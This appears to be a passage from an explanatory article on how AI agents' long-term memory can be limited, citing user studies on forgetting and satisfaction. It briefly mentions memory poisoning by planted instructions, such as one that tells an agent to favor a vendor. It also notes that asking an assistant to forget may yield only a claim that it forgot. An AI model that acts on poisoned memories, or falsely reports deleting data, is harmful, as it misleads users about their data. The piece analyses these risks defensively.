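Du describes an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and regularly summarizes its history. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. The instruction comes up only once, so it may disappear after a few rounds of summarizing, and the agent then calls the database. A rule that keeps only what the agent uses often could lose the instruction in the same way.

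Deciding what not to keep may be easier than predicting what will be useful. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something they later wanted it to forget. Its 15 categories of incidents include some familiar from privacy law, such as health and political beliefs, and less familiar ones, such as negative self-image and conflicts with acquaintances. A user might let the assistant remember that they work in the technology industry but not that they are secretly looking for a new job.

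The FENCE system asks users once which categories to protect. A small model on the user's side then checks each message. If a conversation falls into a protected category, the assistant can use it for the current task, but nothing from it enters long-term memory. By default, the conversation itself disappears after 24 hours.

On 1,300 test messages, the small model found 82% of the category labels that human reviewers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and a similar share of its labels were wrong. A wrong label can make the agent lose an entire conversation, and one participant said that a long chat may hold months of unrelated material. The same participant wanted the assistant to remember a story character's traumatic past.

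With category rules, an agent doesn't have to predict which memories will be useful, but the rules protect the user's secrets more than the memory's reliability. For example, a planted instruction to favor one vendor fits none of the 15 categories.

### What users want and what they notice

Xu and colleagues also tested FENCE with 15 people, who found it more trustworthy and easier to understand than ordinary memory settings. People with ongoing projects valued memory because it saved them from repeating themselves, and one let the assistant keep their professional background for that reason. Memory was less useful to people who used AI for one-off questions.

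There seem to be no good figures on how often people review their assistant's memories. The nearest evidence comes from the part of Xu and colleagues' study that used ordinary memory settings, in which participants were asked to deal with information they did not want remembered. Only three of the 15 found the memory settings by themselves. Seven told the AI to forget, but Ohrimenko found that this may produce only a claim that it has forgotten. Two deleted the conversation. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to rely on an employee to spot a false address in a list of memories.

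Users may not notice a smaller memory most of the time. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 users of an AI diary companion over four months. The software randomly gave each session one of seven kinds of memory, ranging from a summary of past conversations to that summary plus all earlier messages. Accuracy on recall questions ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across the seven, but average satisfaction barely changed.

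One reason is that memory came up in only 1.4% of the users' messages. Users referred to something from the past in 48 of the 1,270 sessions with usable ratings. In those sessions, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the companion showed that it remembered than when it didn't. Because these sessions make up less than 4% of the total, going from constant failure to constant success in them would raise average satisfaction across all sessions by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

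The companion, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, also rarely mentioned facts it could recall. With all earlier messages in its context, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts but mentioned only 7.9% of them in its normal replies. The experiment suggests that a summary can be enough for this kind of use, and the full history needed 22 times as many input tokens. It doesn't show that users would accept a companion with no memory, because Sumida and colleagues included a summary in every setup.

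### Which limits can three different agents bear?

A support bot that answers one question and closes the case can work under almost any memory limit. The customer's order is in the company's database, and staff can write the return policy into the bot's instructions. With memory off, the bot would no longer learn rules such as who qualifies for an express replacement, but staff could review past cases and add them to the instructions.

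A personal assistant loses much of its value if it forgets everything. It can do without most sensitive disclosures and without one-time details such as last month's hotel booking, but it needs to keep preferences and contacts for years. It also needs some way to learn that a contact has changed, such as asking the user to confirm.

For a coding agent that works on one project for months, exact details and old warnings matter most. Fixed expiry or repeated summarizing could remove the warning about the production database. The agent would lose less by deleting methods that fail its tests, or by keeping a separate memory for each project. It would also lose little by deleting personal data, but few of its memories concern people, so this would remove few places where an attacker could hide poison.

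The table applies the evidence above to the three agents. The entries are judgments, because no experiment has compared these limits across all three.

| Limit | One-off support bot | Personal assistant | Months-long coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | Yes | No | No |
| Every entry expires after 30 days | Yes | Only for one-time details | No, rare warnings would disappear |
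| Summaries replace full records | Yes | For casual conversation, but not for contacts | No, exact values would disappear |
| Separate stores | Yes, one per customer | Yes, with some facts repeated | Yes, one per project |
| No sensitive personal data | Yes | Yes, if the user can make exceptions | Yes, at little cost |
| Nothing from outside content | Yes | Only if the user can confirm real updates | No, it learns from error messages and documentation |
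| Deletion of records that led to poor results | Seldom needed | Risky, because results are hard to judge | Yes, if reliable tests exist |
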